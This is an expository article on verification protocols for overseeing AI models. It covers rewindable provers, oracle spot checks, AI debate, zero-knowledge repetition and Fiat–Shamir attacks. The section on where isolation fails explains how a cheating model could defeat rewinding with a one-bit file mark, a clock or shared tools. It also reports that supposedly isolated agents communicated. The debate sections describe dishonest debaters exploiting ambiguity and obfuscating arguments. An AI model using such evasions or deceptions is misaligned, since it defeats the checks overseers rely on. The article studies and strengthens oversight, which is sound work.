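Guan and colleagues use this to replace the long messages in *interactive oracle proofs*. In these protocols, the prover sends a long string in each round and the verifier reads only a few symbols of it. In the rewindable version, the prover computes the string but does not send it. The verifier saves the prover's state at that moment and restores it each time it wants to read another symbol. If ρ₁, …, ρⱼ₋₁ are the messages the verifier has sent so far, the answers to all possible queries q define a string

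sⱼ(q) = P(ρ₁, …, ρⱼ₋₁, q).

This string is fixed before the verifier chooses q. Any strategy for cheating the rewindable protocol therefore also cheats the original one, so the error does not increase. The verifier's simultaneous queries count as one round.

Two separated provers can replace a rewindable prover, but with a weaker guarantee. The first answers all q queries, and the second answers one of them, chosen at random. The verifier rejects if their answers to that query differ. If the first prover lets only one answer depend on the other queries, the verifier catches it with probability only 1/q. Guan and colleagues show that an error of e in the rewindable protocol becomes at most 1 − (1 − e)/q with two provers. For e = 1/3 and 100 queries, this bound is about 0.993, so the verifier would need more than 4,000 sequential runs to guarantee an error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, compared with 26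 for the rewindable protocol.

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) had already described a similar idea for AI debate, in which a debater may question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. This makes it harder to exploit ambiguous terms. In one physics debate, a dishonest debater argued that an iceberg's displacement increases when trapped air escapes, so water spills out of the tub. In the first step, "the iceberg" meant only the ice, but in the second it had to include the air. An earlier copy of the debater doesn't know which step its opponent will attack, so it can't choose the meaning that defends that step.

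Human debaters cannot be copied, so the project proposed teams of two, with one member of each team leaving the room. If a debater suspects that an opponent has changed its meaning, the opponent's absent teammate answers the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. The challenger's own absent teammate then has to guess which answer came from the person who had left. A correct guess wins the debate, because it suggests that the later context changed the answer. The researchers had not tested this version.

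### Checking a computation built on judgements

The main theorem of Guan and colleagues applies to computations that use an *oracle*, a source of answers whose workings the verifier cannot see. The oracle might be a human expert. In one of their examples, a language model analyses hundreds of pages of company records to determine which laws the company has broken. An expert could check any small judgement in this analysis, but checking all of them would cost too much.

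The protocol has three steps:

1. The model writes out the whole computation, including the answer it says the oracle would give to each question. It encodes this record so that any two different records differ in many places. It then keeps the encoded record instead of sending it.
2. The verifier uses rewinding to read parts of the record and checks that the final output follows from the listed answers.
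3. The verifier picks a few of the listed questions at random, puts them to the oracle and compares the answers.

A few random checks will probably miss a single false answer, so the theorem assumes that the computation is *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same as long as at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. To get a false output, the model has to falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers, and t random checks miss all of the false ones with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ.

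The verifier makes (ln 6)/ε checks, rounded up, which reduces this probability to at most 1/6. Errors in checking the computation and in recovering the listed answers add at most 1/12 each, so the total error is at most 1/3. With ε = 0.1, the verifier asks the oracle 18 questions, however many answers the full computation needs. The verifier must choose these questions after the model has fixed its record, because otherwise the model could answer only those questions correctly.

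Let N be the size of the computation, including its input and output. One run has these properties:

| Quantity | Bound for one run |
|---|---|
| Chance that an honest prover passes | 1 |
| Soundness error, even with unlimited computing power | At most 1/3 |
| Rounds | Proportional to log N |
| Oracle queries by the verifier | Proportional to 1/ε |
| Prover's time | Proportional to N, plus about 1/ε |
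| Verifier's time | About the length of the input and output, plus 1/ε |

The last two rows leave out some logarithmic factors. The verifier must also process a description of the computation once beforehand, in time roughly proportional to N, but can reuse the result for other inputs.

Earlier protocols by Chen and colleagues don't use rewinding. Those that are sound against any prover are slower, because the number of rounds grows with the depth of the computation (the length of its longest chain of dependent steps). Their constant-round protocol relies on cryptography and is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

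Some assumption like robustness is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient protocol of this kind works for every computation with an oracle. If the output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is reasonable, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake could overturn would not mean much. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing questions or taking the majority view of several people.

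This kind of redundancy does not help with every task. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if all of them are. To hide one bad clause, the model has to falsify one answer in 1,000. If the computation instead asks many people about each clause and takes the majority view, the model has to falsify about half of the answers on the bad clause, or about one in 2,000 overall. Majority votes protect against people's scattered mistakes, but a cheating model can concentrate its false answers on one clause, so the verifier would still need thousands of checks to catch it.

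An error of 2⁻⁴⁰ requires 26 runs, which Guan and colleagues do in sequence, but their proof implies that the runs could also be simultaneous. Each query depends only on the history of its own run, so 26 separate copies started from the same saved state would give the same answers as one model rewound 26 times. If one run takes 20 rounds, running the copies simultaneously would reduce the total from 520 rounds to 20.

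Unlike in ordinary parallel repetition, no copy would see another copy's questions, and the error would still be at most 3⁻²⁶. But the verifier could no longer stop early. In sequence, a cheating prover fails after at most 1.5 runs on average, while the simultaneous version always uses all 26.

The verifier can also make a single run stricter. With ε = 0.1, the verifier asks the oracle 468 questions over the 26 runs. A single run needs only 270 to bring the chance of missing every false answer below 2⁻⁴¹, as long as its other checks are also strict enough. Guan and colleagues used this approach in their experiments.

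### Two experiments

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small neural network that predicted the digit from only six of an image's non-zero pixels, which Guan and colleagues call a *view*. It was right for 59.4% of random views. The computation took many random views of one image and reported whether more than half of the network's predictions matched a given digit.

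Guan and colleagues used 50 images and increased the number of views from 256 to about 67 million. They worked out the robustness of each computation exactly by counting how many guesses would have to change to reverse the result. The median ε was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size. They ran the protocol once for each image and size, with an error below 2⁻⁴⁰. The table gives medians, with times as multiples of the time needed to do the whole computation directly.

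| Views | Oracle queries by the verifier | Time to compute directly | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 μs | 6,976 × | 4,809 × |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 μs | 46 × | 117 × |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.17 × | 61 × |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39 × | 59 × |
| 67.1 million | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12 × | 59 × |

The number of oracle queries hardly changes, because it depends on ε and not on the number of views. At the largest size, the verifier made about 840,000 times fewer queries than the full computation. It became faster than direct computation at about seven million views. Here the network's guesses were computed in advance, so each query was a table lookup. With a slower oracle, the verifier would become faster than direct computation with far fewer views. If a person needed a minute for each answer, 80 answers would take 80 minutes and 67 million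 would take about 128 years.

The task was much easier than real oversight, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. The verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol is useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, but this computation did neither. They also selected images for which the 256-view computation gave the right digit and had ε of at least 1/8, so the results don't show how common robustness is. The experiment measured costs, and the soundness bound comes from the proof.

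The second experiment compared rewinding with a cryptographic method. Flock is a fast system for proving that someone has correctly computed many values of the hash function BLAKE3. Its prover commits to long strings by hashing them. Guan and colleagues removed these commitments and had the verifier rewind the prover before each query instead. On a single processor core, the prover's time fell from 89.9 to 46.7 milliseconds on the smallest task and from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds on the largest. The speed-up was between 1.8 and 2.1 times on every task.

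Leaving out the hashing accounts for only part of this gain. The rewindable version also computes parts of the strings only when the verifier asks for them, is designed for a lower security level, and does its arithmetic with smaller numbers. The computation had no oracle, so this experiment did not involve spot checks of judgements. The prover in both experiments was an ordinary program, not a language model that the verifier had to save and restore.

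### Where isolation fails

Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if the prover can use external storage that the verifier does not rewind. One bit of storage can be enough. Suppose the verifier in the triangle game always asks about two different corners and rewinds the model between the questions. If the model can leave a mark in a file when it answers the first question, it can answer "red" when there is no mark and "blue" when there is one. It then passes every time without recording which corner the verifier asked about.

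A clock could serve the same purpose, because the second question comes later than the first. If the verifier uses two copies at the same time, each copy could learn which one it is from a machine name or a process number. Adding questions in which both copies get the same corner, as in the original game, protects against this kind of leak but not against one that reveals the other question.

| What a copy can find out | Error if the corners always differ | Error in the original game |
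|---|---|---|
| Only its own question | 2/3 | 7/9 |
| Also whether it is the first or second copy | 1 | 7/9 |
| Also the other copy's question | 1 | 1 |

Leaks between separate runs do less damage. In Feige's game, each linked pair of copies doubles the verifier's error. If five pairs form among 40 copies, the error rises from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻³⁵. If all 40 copies pair up, the error is no lower with fresh instances than with a single pair of provers.

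Shared tools can carry these messages even if the instances have no direct connection. If two instances use the same search service, file store or software cache, one could notice traces of the other's activity. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated.

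Persistent memory lets a model keep notes from one session to the next. Notes from a completed run do not help the model cheat in the next one if the verifier draws fresh questions, because the proof for sequential repetition already allows for memory. But notes that survive a rewind within a run, or pass between simultaneous runs, are dangerous because they let the model's answer to one question depend on another question.

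The verifier therefore must restore everything that could influence the model's answers, including its files and the state of its tools. Guan and colleagues suggest running the prover on trusted hardware or in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state the verifier can save. A verifier that can only send questions to a company's server has to trust the company to restore the right state.

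Guan and colleagues exclude the work of saving and restoring the prover from their bounds. The verifier restores the prover at most once per query, and both of their implementations do so before every query. For a real model, each restore means copying its state. Using separate copies avoids repeatedly rewinding one model, but each copy needs its own memory and has to load the material it will answer questions about.

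## Secrecy and proofs without a live verifier

A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Repeating such a proof in parallel can lower the soundness error as much as repeating it in sequence, but it can also reveal more than the truth of the claim.

The standard example is a protocol that Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson published in 1986. The prover knows how to colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. It wants to prove this without showing the colouring. One run works like this:

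1. The prover randomly swaps the three colours around, for example turning every red point green, and locks each point's colour in its own safe.
2. The verifier picks a random line.
3. The prover opens the two safes at the ends of that line, and the verifier accepts if the colours differ.

In practice the safes are encrypted messages or similar *commitments*, which the verifier can't read and the prover can't change. If the graph has E lines and no valid colouring, at least one line has a fault, so the soundness error is at most 1 − 1/E, as Block (2026) explains in a lecture. For a graph with 1,097 lines, like the one in the speed-of-light experiment, reducing the error to 2⁻⁴⁰ takes 30,402 runs.

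### The simulator

In each run, the verifier sees only two different random colours, which it could have made up itself. To turn this into a proof of secrecy, cryptographers construct a *simulator*, a program that doesn't know the colouring but produces transcripts that look just like real ones. It has to work even if the verifier picks its lines by some cunning rule:

1. The simulator guesses which line the verifier will pick. It puts two different random colours in the safes at the ends of that line, and red in all the others.
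2. It shows the locked safes to the verifier's program. If the program picks the guessed line, the simulator opens the two safes and keeps the transcript.
3. Otherwise, it restores the program to its starting state and tries again with a new guess.

The program can't see into the safes, so its choice doesn't depend on the guess, and the simulator succeeds after about E attempts on average. The verifier therefore can't learn anything from a real transcript that it couldn't learn from one it produced alone. The protocol remains sound because a cheating prover can't rewind a live verifier.

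### Secrecy in sequence

The original definition of zero knowledge covered only a single run. Goldreich and Krawczyk, in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, showed that a protocol can meet this definition and still leak a secret when run twice. Their prover has a list of random-looking passwords that no efficient program can find. The verifier sends a random string. If the string is on the list, the prover reveals a secret, and otherwise it replies with a password from the list. In the first run, the verifier has almost no chance of guessing a password, and the reply looks random. In the second run, the verifier sends that password and gets the secret.

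A stronger definition requires the simulator to work whatever *prior information* the verifier has. The password protocol fails this test in a single run, because a verifier that already has a password gets the secret. Goldreich and Oren proved that protocols that pass the test remain zero-knowledge when repeated in sequence. The simulator produces a transcript of run 1, gives it to the verifier's program as prior information for run 2, and so on. Its total work is the sum of the work for each run. For 30,402 runs on a graph with 1,097 lines, it needs about 33 million attempts on average.

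### How parallel copies can leak

With k parallel copies, the simulator has to fill all the safes before the verifier picks any line, so it must guess k lines at once. Guessing them all correctly takes about Eᵏ attempts, or 1.2 million for two copies of the same graph and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for ten.

The failure of one simulator doesn't prove that anything leaks. But Goldreich and Krawczyk constructed a case in which parallel repetition does reveal a secret. It uses a huge number of numbered password lists and two protocols:

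- In the first, the prover announces a random list number. If the verifier replies with a password from that list, the prover reveals the secret.
- In the second, the verifier names a list, and the prover sends a password from it.

Each protocol is zero-knowledge on its own because there are so many lists that prior information can help with only a tiny fraction of them. When the protocols run together, the verifier waits for the list number in the first, asks for a password from that list in the second, and uses it to get the secret. The cheating prover in the locked-safe attack passes messages between copies in a similar way. If the protocols ran in sequence, the verifier would have to ask for a password before it knew which list it needed, or after the first protocol had ended. The two protocols can also be combined into one that leaks the secret when the verifier runs two copies in parallel.

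This example is artificial, and for decades nobody knew whether the three-colouring protocol had the same problem. Goldreich and Krawczyk showed that no *black-box* simulator could work for enough parallel copies of it, unless three-colouring is an easy problem. Black-box simulators are the usual kind, and they run the verifier's program without examining its code. Rotem's *Goldreich-Krawczyk Revisited* extends this result to the parallel repetition of any public-coin proof. A simulator that examined the code might still have worked, since Barak had shown that such simulators can sometimes succeed where black-box ones fail.

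Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum (2021), in *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes*, ruled this out for a natural version of the protocol, in which the prover locks the colours by encrypting them. They assumed that a standard lattice problem called learning with errors is hard. They considered a verifier that chooses its lines by applying a hash function to the locked safes. Anyone can later recompute the hash and see that the verifier didn't choose the lines to suit the prover, so the transcript would convince other people too. If a simulator existed, it could produce such transcripts without knowing a colouring. It could also forge them for graphs that have no colouring, because otherwise its failures would reveal which graphs those are. They built a hash function that makes these forgeries infeasible, so no simulator can exist.

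The verifier does not necessarily learn the colouring, but it gains evidence it could not have produced alone. A different way of locking the colours might still keep parallel copies secret. Goldreich presents this as a challenge for future research in his comments on the work of Holmgren and colleagues.

The verifier can avoid the problem by locking up its questions before the prover locks the colours. Block describes this as a simple fix that adds two messages. The simulator lets the verifier's program reveal its questions, rewinds the program to just after it locked them, and fills the safes to match. The proof then takes five messages, however many copies it contains.

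### Questions from a hash function

The hashing verifier in that proof uses the *Fiat–Shamir method*, which Fiat and Shamir introduced in 1986 to remove the verifier from public-coin protocols. In a three-message protocol, the prover sends a first message, the verifier asks a random question and the prover replies. Under this method, the prover instead computes the question by hashing the claim and its first message. It can then publish the transcript for anyone to check. Many digital signatures work this way. The signer claims to know a secret key, and the hash also covers the document.

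A cheating prover can now see the question before it shows anyone its first message. If it can't answer the question, it can change the message and hash again, and nobody sees the failed attempts.

Suppose a protocol consists of 128 runs, each with error 1/2. In every run the verifier's question is a single bit, and a cheating prover can prepare for 0 or for 1, but not both. Against a live verifier, the cheating prover passes all 128 runs with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, whether the runs are sequential or parallel.

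If the runs are in sequence, the question in each run is a hash of everything up to that run's first message. The cheat prepares for 0 in run 1 and changes its first message until the hash gives 0. It then completes run 1, keeps it and does the same in run 2. Let m be the average number of attempts per run. The cheat always makes one attempt, and half the time it has to start that run again, so

m = 1 + m/2, which gives m = 2.

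All 128 runs take 256 attempts on average, and the chance of needing more than 350 is below one in a million.

If the copies run in parallel, a single hash of all 128 first messages gives all 128 questions. Changing any of these messages changes every question, so the cheat can't keep the copies in which it was lucky. Each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so the cheat needs 2¹²⁸ attempts on average. At a trillion attempts per second, that would take about 10¹⁹ years.

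Blocks of parallel copies in sequence fall between these extremes. With K blocks, the cheat needs about K × 2^(128/K) attempts.

| Blocks in sequence | Copies per block | Error against a live verifier | Average attempts with hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸ |
| 2 | 64 | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁶⁵ |
| 4 | 32 | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2³⁴, or 17 billion |
| 8 | 16 | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2¹⁹, or 524,288 |
| 128 | 1 | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 256 |

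The attack works even if the hash behaves like a perfectly random function, so a better hash function would not help. Like the simulator, the cheating prover rewinds the verifier after a bad question and keeps the runs that went well. Rotem shows that this holds for any proof of a hard claim that has a black-box simulator. Repeating such a proof in sequence keeps it zero-knowledge, but the Fiat–Shamir version of the repeated proof is unsound.

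### Why extra rounds cost security

The same weakness affects many protocols with several rounds, even if nobody designed them as repetitions. Suppose a protocol has μ rounds after the prover's opening message, and error ε against a live verifier. Attema, Fehr and Klooß (2023), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)*, explain that a cheat who can compute Q hashes succeeds with probability at most about

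Q^μ × ε.

For sequential repetition, the true figure is close to this. With two runs of 2⁶⁴ possible questions each, ε is 2⁻¹²⁸. A cheat who can compute 2⁶⁰ hashes uses half of them on each run and succeeds with probability (2⁵⁹/2⁶⁴)², or about one in a thousand. In a single run with 2¹²⁸ possible questions, the same number of hashes would give a success probability of 2⁻⁶⁸.

Designers have often ignored this loss. In *Fiat-Shamir Security of FRI and Related SNARKs*, Block, Garreta and colleagues (2023) warn that many protocols had security proofs only for their interactive versions. They say that even a 30% loss, from 100 bits of security to 70, would be "devastating" in practice, and that two rounds are enough to cause it.

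Some protocols lose much less. Attema and colleagues proved that for a large class, the *special-sound* protocols, the cheat's probability of success grows only by a factor of Q + 1, however many rounds there are. With an error of 2⁻¹²⁸ and 2⁴⁰ hashes, it is about 2⁻⁸⁸. In these protocols, anyone who can answer enough different questions must know the secret. A cheat typically needs just one lucky question, in any round, and can then follow the protocol honestly to the end. The error against a live verifier already includes the chance of luck in every round, so Q retries multiply it by only about Q.

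Running several copies of such a protocol in parallel brings the larger loss back, because the cheat must get lucky in every copy but can do so in different rounds for different copies. Suppose there are eight copies with two rounds each, and the cheat has a 2⁻¹⁷ chance of getting lucky in each round of a copy. The error is about 2⁻¹⁶ per copy and 2⁻¹²⁸ for all eight. The cheat retries the first round until any four copies are lucky, which takes about 2⁶² attempts. It keeps those four and retries the second round until the other four are lucky, which takes about 2⁶⁸ attempts. With only one round and the same error per copy, it would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

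### A broken signature scheme

In 2019, researchers found this weakness in MQDSS, a candidate in the US standards agency's competition for quantum-resistant signatures. Its five-message protocol has two rounds, with 31 possible questions in the first and two in the second. A forger can pass a copy by guessing either question correctly, so the error per copy is 1/2 + 1/62, or about 0.516. The designers used 135 parallel copies, which bring the overall error just below 2⁻¹²⁸.

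Kales and Zaverucha (2019), in *Forgery Attacks on MQDSSv2.0*, attacked the two rounds separately:

1. The forger varies a random value in the signature until it has guessed the first question correctly in at least 41 of the 135 copies. Ordinary luck would give it about four.
2. In those 41 copies, it can now answer either second question. It retries the second round until it has guessed the other 94 questions correctly, which takes about 2⁹⁴ attempts.

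They estimated the total at about 2⁹⁵ hash computations, roughly eight billion times fewer than the intended 2¹²⁸. This is still far too many to carry out, so they tested the attack on a version with 40 copies, which should have had about 38 bits of security. A standard desktop PC forged signatures in one to twelve minutes. MQDSS would need about 184 copies to restore 128 bits of security.

The designers confirmed the attack the next day. Their security proof was correct but allowed for a large loss, which they had ignored when choosing the number of copies. They wrote that they had considered this looseness "a proof-artifact", and that the attack showed part of it was real. The general bound above guarantees only about 65 bits of security for MQDSS, so its actual security could be anywhere from there to 95 bits.

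Kales and Zaverucha (2020), in *An Attack on Some Signature Schemes Constructed from Five-Pass Identification Schemes*, found that the attack also works on the signature scheme PKP-DSS. The designers of a later candidate, CROSS, took the attack into account when setting its parameters, but a stronger version of the attack still reduced the scheme's security. CROSS has two possible second questions, and it shortens its signatures by asking the one with the shorter answer a fixed, large number of times. Battagliola, Longo and colleagues, in *A Revision of CROSS Security*, showed that a forger does better by preparing for this question slightly more often than it will come up. In the worst case, a version tuned for short signatures and meant to have 128 bits of security, a forgery takes an estimated 2⁹⁷ or so basic operations. The fast versions of CROSS, which use a more even mix of questions,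 keep their intended security.

Quantum computers would make private retries more effective even with one round. Don, Fehr and Majenz (2020) showed in *The Measure-and-Reprogram Technique 2.0* that a forger's success probability can grow with the square of the number of hash computations. The 128 parallel copies in the earlier example would then withstand only about 2⁶⁴ hash computations, and a designer would need 256 copies to get back to 2¹²⁸.

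To be safe against private retries, a protocol needs a small error in each round, not just over the whole conversation. Cryptographers call this *round-by-round soundness*. Once a cheating prover is on course to fail, the next question is very unlikely to change that, whatever the prover does. Block and colleagues proved this for FRI, a many-round protocol that helps secure hundreds of millions of dollars on Ethereum. Repeating any public-coin proof enough times in parallel gives it the same property, but repeating it sequentially doesn't, because a single retry is often enough for the prover to pass the current run.

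### One attempt per run

A live verifier makes sequential repetition safe by giving the prover only one attempt at each run. This is also why Guan and colleagues could settle for 40 bits of security with a rewound prover. The verifier loses this protection if it lets the prover redo a failed run and carry on from there. In a check of 40 runs, each with error 1/2, a cheating prover would then get through after about 80 attempts.

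## How many rounds a single proof or debate needs

If a verifier has a limited number of rounds, shortening the protocol can help as much as repeating it fewer times. Halving the rounds in each run halves the total for a sequence of runs.

### Halving the rounds of a proof

Babai and Moran (1988) showed how to halve the number of rounds in any sufficiently long public-coin proof, in which the verifier sends only random coin tosses. Their method reorders some messages and uses parallel copies to keep the proof sound.

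Two rounds contain four messages: question, reply, question, reply. Swapping the first reply and the second question would put both questions before both replies, so the exchange would fit into one round. But the prover would then know the second question when it wrote its first reply, which can make cheating easy. Suppose the prover must guess heads or tails before the verifier tosses a coin, and passes if it guesses right. It passes half the time, but would pass every time if it saw the result first.

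To prevent this, the verifier tosses one coin for each of m parallel copies, and the prover must name the same side in all of them. The verifier then picks one copy at random and ignores the rest. The prover does best by naming the side that came up more often, but when m is large, that side accounts for only slightly more than half of the coins.

| Copies | Prover's chance of passing |
|---|---|
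| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 11 | 62% |
| 101 | 54% |
| 1,001 | 51% |

In a longer proof, the same idea turns two rounds into one:

1. The verifier sends its first question together with m independent versions of its second question.
2. The prover sends one first reply, which applies to every copy, and m second replies, one for each version of the second question.
3. The verifier picks a copy at random, and the proof continues with that copy alone. The verifier sends its choice along with its next question, so the choice adds no round.

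An honest prover can send the same first reply as before, so true claims are no less likely to be accepted. After the last round, the verifier has no questions left, so it evaluates every copy and accepts if a majority of them accept.

The verifier should drop all but one of the m copies after each swap. If it kept them all, the next swap would need m new copies of each, and ten swaps would produce m¹⁰ copies.

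### What the halving costs

The number of copies has to grow with the length of the prover's first reply. If that reply has 1,000 bits, the prover can choose among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ replies, and some will by chance suit more of the copies than expected. By Hoeffding's inequality, 36,044 copies are enough to keep any reply from gaining more than 0.1 in its chance of passing, except with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. If the second question and its reply also have 1,000 bits each, saving one round increases their combined length from 2,000 bits to about 72 million.

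Babai and Moran's general proof needs more copies, because the small gains from many swaps could add up. They first repeat the whole proof in parallel to make its error tiny. If the repeated proof has t messages and s bits in total, they use 4st copies for each swap. For ten rounds (20 messages) and 10,000 bits, that means 800,000 copies and up to eight billion bits.

Halving the number of rounds three times turns an eight-round proof into a one-round proof. Each halving roughly squares the total length, so even without the other factors, 1,000 bits would become about 10²⁴. Theorists still count this as efficient because s⁸, where s is the original length, is a polynomial. In this sense, a proof with any fixed number of rounds can prove no more than a one-round proof can. The argument fails when the number of rounds grows with the size of the claim. Reducing 1,024 rounds to one takes ten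 halvings, which would raise the length to a power of about 1,000.

The result also covers proofs in which the verifier keeps its coin tosses secret. Babai and Moran cite a theorem by Goldwasser and Sipser that converts any such proof into a public-coin one with at most one extra round.

Halving the number of rounds works even when the verifier consults an oracle, such as a human expert, because the argument doesn't depend on how the verifier reaches its verdict. But Aiello, Goldwasser and Håstad showed that no method that works for every oracle can reduce the number of rounds by more than a constant factor. We therefore can't expect a general way to compress a long proof into a few rounds when the verifier relies on human judgement.

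### Provers who oppose each other

A verifier can also save rounds by adding a second, opposing prover. In a *refereed game*, one prover tries to get the claim accepted and the other tries to get it rejected. Each sees only the messages it exchanges with the verifier.

*Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) describes what these games can decide when the provers have unlimited computing power. One-round games, in which both provers answer at the same time, can decide exactly the problems in *PSPACE*, which a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. With polynomially many rounds, the games can decide exactly the problems in *EXP*, which allows running time that grows exponentially with a polynomial in that length.

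The table compares refereed games with other arrangements that Gutoski (2010) reviews in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*. NP is the class of claims that have short written proofs, and NEXP is the corresponding class for proofs of exponential length.

| Provers | One round | Polynomially many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One prover | Probably little more than NP | PSPACE |
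| Two opponents with private messages | PSPACE | EXP |
| Two allies who cannot communicate | NEXP | NEXP |

A single prover cannot cover PSPACE in any fixed number of rounds unless several classes that theorists believe to be different are the same. One round is enough if the prover has an opponent. Gutoski and Watrous noted that refereed games with a small fixed number of rounds, but more than one, might have the power of PSPACE, EXP or something in between, and Gutoski still listed the question as open in 2010.

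### What another turn of debate can settle

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers, and each can read everything the other has written. A human or a weaker model then judges the debate. A *turn* is one uninterrupted message from one debater. When the debaters alternate, each turn can start only after the previous one ends, so the number of turns determines the delay, as the number of rounds does in a proof.

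The number of turns also limits which questions a debate can settle. Consider a delivery company that wants a schedule for its vans:

- **One turn.** Is there a schedule that meets every deadline? The first debater writes one down, and the judge checks it.
- **Two turns.** Is there a schedule that still works if any one van breaks down? The first debater writes a schedule, the second names a van, and the judge checks that case.
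- **Three turns.** Is there a schedule that the company can repair after any breakdown? The first debater now needs another turn to describe the repair.

If more breakdowns can follow, each adds two turns. Written as a formula, the claim is true if

there is an a₁ such that for every b₁ there is an a₂ such that for every b₂ … the judge accepts,

where the a's are the first debater's messages and the b's are the second's. The number of alternations between "there is" and "for every" is what theorists use to define the levels of the *polynomial hierarchy*. Most of them expect every level to contain problems that the level below does not, so every extra turn should allow the judge to settle some new questions.

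Babai and Moran's swap can't remove these turns. The swap works because the verifier's questions are random and don't depend on the prover's reply, so the verifier can draw them early. But a critic's objection depends on the answer. For example, the second debater has to see a schedule before naming the van whose breakdown would ruin it.

Irving and colleagues proved, as Chen and colleagues describe, that debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. A computer can work out who should win by searching the tree of possible debates one branch at a time, which takes a lot of time but little memory. Refereed games can go further, up to EXP, because their messages are private, so the computer can't evaluate each branch separately.

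### Reading less without adding turns

More turns don't necessarily mean more work for the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the judge has to look at. They model the disputed question as a circuit of simple logic gates, where each gate computes one bit from two earlier ones. For a circuit with s gates, the judge needs to read at most

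log₂ s + 3 bits.

The first debater writes down the value of every gate in the circuit. If the final output is false, at least one gate's value doesn't follow from that gate's inputs, and the second debater points to such a gate. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits after only two turns: 20 to identify the gate, one for its claimed value and two for its inputs.

This is close to the minimum number of bits a judge must read. A judge that reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can check at most 2ᵏ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every one of a million input bits, the judge must therefore read at least 20 bits.

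The first debater, however, has to write a million bits. A second method needs far less writing but more turns. Suppose the first debater claims the circuit's output is 0, and the last gate is an AND gate, which gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. At least one of its inputs must be 0, and the first debater points to it. If that input comes from an OR gate, which gives 0 only if both its inputs are 0, the second debater points to an input that it says is 1. The debaters continue down the circuit, one bit per turn, until they reach an input bit that the judge can look up. The first debater wins if that bit is 0.

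This takes as many turns as the circuit has layers. The table compares the two methods for circuits with about a million gates.

| Method | Turns | Bits written | Bits read by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out every gate, then point to an error | 2 | About 1,000,000 | 23 |
| Walk down a circuit with 20 layers | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Walk down a circuit with 1,000 layers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

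Intermediate arrangements are possible too. In a computation of a million steps, where each step turns one short state into the next, the first debater could write out the state after every thousandth step. The second debater would choose a stretch that starts from a correct state and ends in a wrong one. The first debater would then fill in that stretch, and the second would point to a single bad step. This takes four turns instead of two, but the first debater writes about 2,000 states instead of a million.

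| Turns | Intermediate states written |
|---|---|
| 2 | 999,999 |
| 4 | 1,998 |
| 6 | 297 |
| 12 | 54 |
| 40 | 20 |

In every row, the judge reads about 20 bits to locate the disputed step, then checks it. The first few extra turns account for most of the reduction in the amount written.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same idea to the judge's work. After a debate, one debater can write out how the judge would reach its verdict, and the other can point to a mistake. The researchers prove that for any question a debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Letting the judge toss coins doesn't lower this number in the cases of most interest.

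### When nobody can find the error

These results assume that the honest debater can always find the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains how this assumption can fail. A dishonest debater can divide an easy question into subclaims so difficult that its opponent cannot tell which one is false, even if both know that one of them must be. This *obfuscated arguments problem* arose unplanned in experiments with human debaters.

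The paper's example of an ordinary debate is a dispute about a large change to a computer program. The critic says that one function gives a wrong result. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to a call to a software library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to check the version number. Without these turns, the programmer would have to document every part of the change in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. An earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras requires debaters to write out the full argument in this way, which protects the honest debater from obfuscation but gives up the advantage of gradually narrowing the dispute.

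Prover-estimator debate also narrows the dispute to one subclaim at a time. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither debater can locate the flaw, the prover can't show which probability is wrong, and the estimator wins. But the estimator can also defeat some correct arguments by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. An honest prover is therefore sure to win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in these probabilities hardly affect the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems, with guarantees that hold in the worst case.

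### Without an opponent

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable models, at least one of which tells the truth. Their own protocols use a single prover and spot checks by a human expert, but most take more rounds. The table gives the number of rounds for a circuit with D layers of gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. In all three cases, the circuit's output must stay correct when a small fraction of the expert's answers are wrong.

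| Provers covered | Questions for the expert | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Any prover | None depends on earlier answers | Proportional to D |
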